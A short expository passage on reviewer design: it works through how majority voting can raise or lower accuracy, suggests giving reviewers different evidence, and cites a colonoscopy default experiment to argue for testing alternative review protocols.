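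A majority vote can be less accurate than a single reviewer. If five independent reviewers are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time. But if each is right only 40% of the time, as could happen if an explanation appeals to a bias most people share, the majority is right 32% of the time. It would therefore be better to give reviewers different evidence than to have all five read the same explanation. One could see only the code, another only the test results, and a third the explanation.

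The alternatives need testing as well. Soll and colleagues describe an experiment with patients overdue for a colonoscopy, in which 63% of those sent a booked appointment had the examination, compared with 85% of those whose letter suggested they book one themselves. The booked appointment was a default, and it did worse even though defaults work very well for pensions. The company could compare one reviewer who spends 20 minutes on the protocol with two who spend ten minutes each without it, using the same mix of old fixes.
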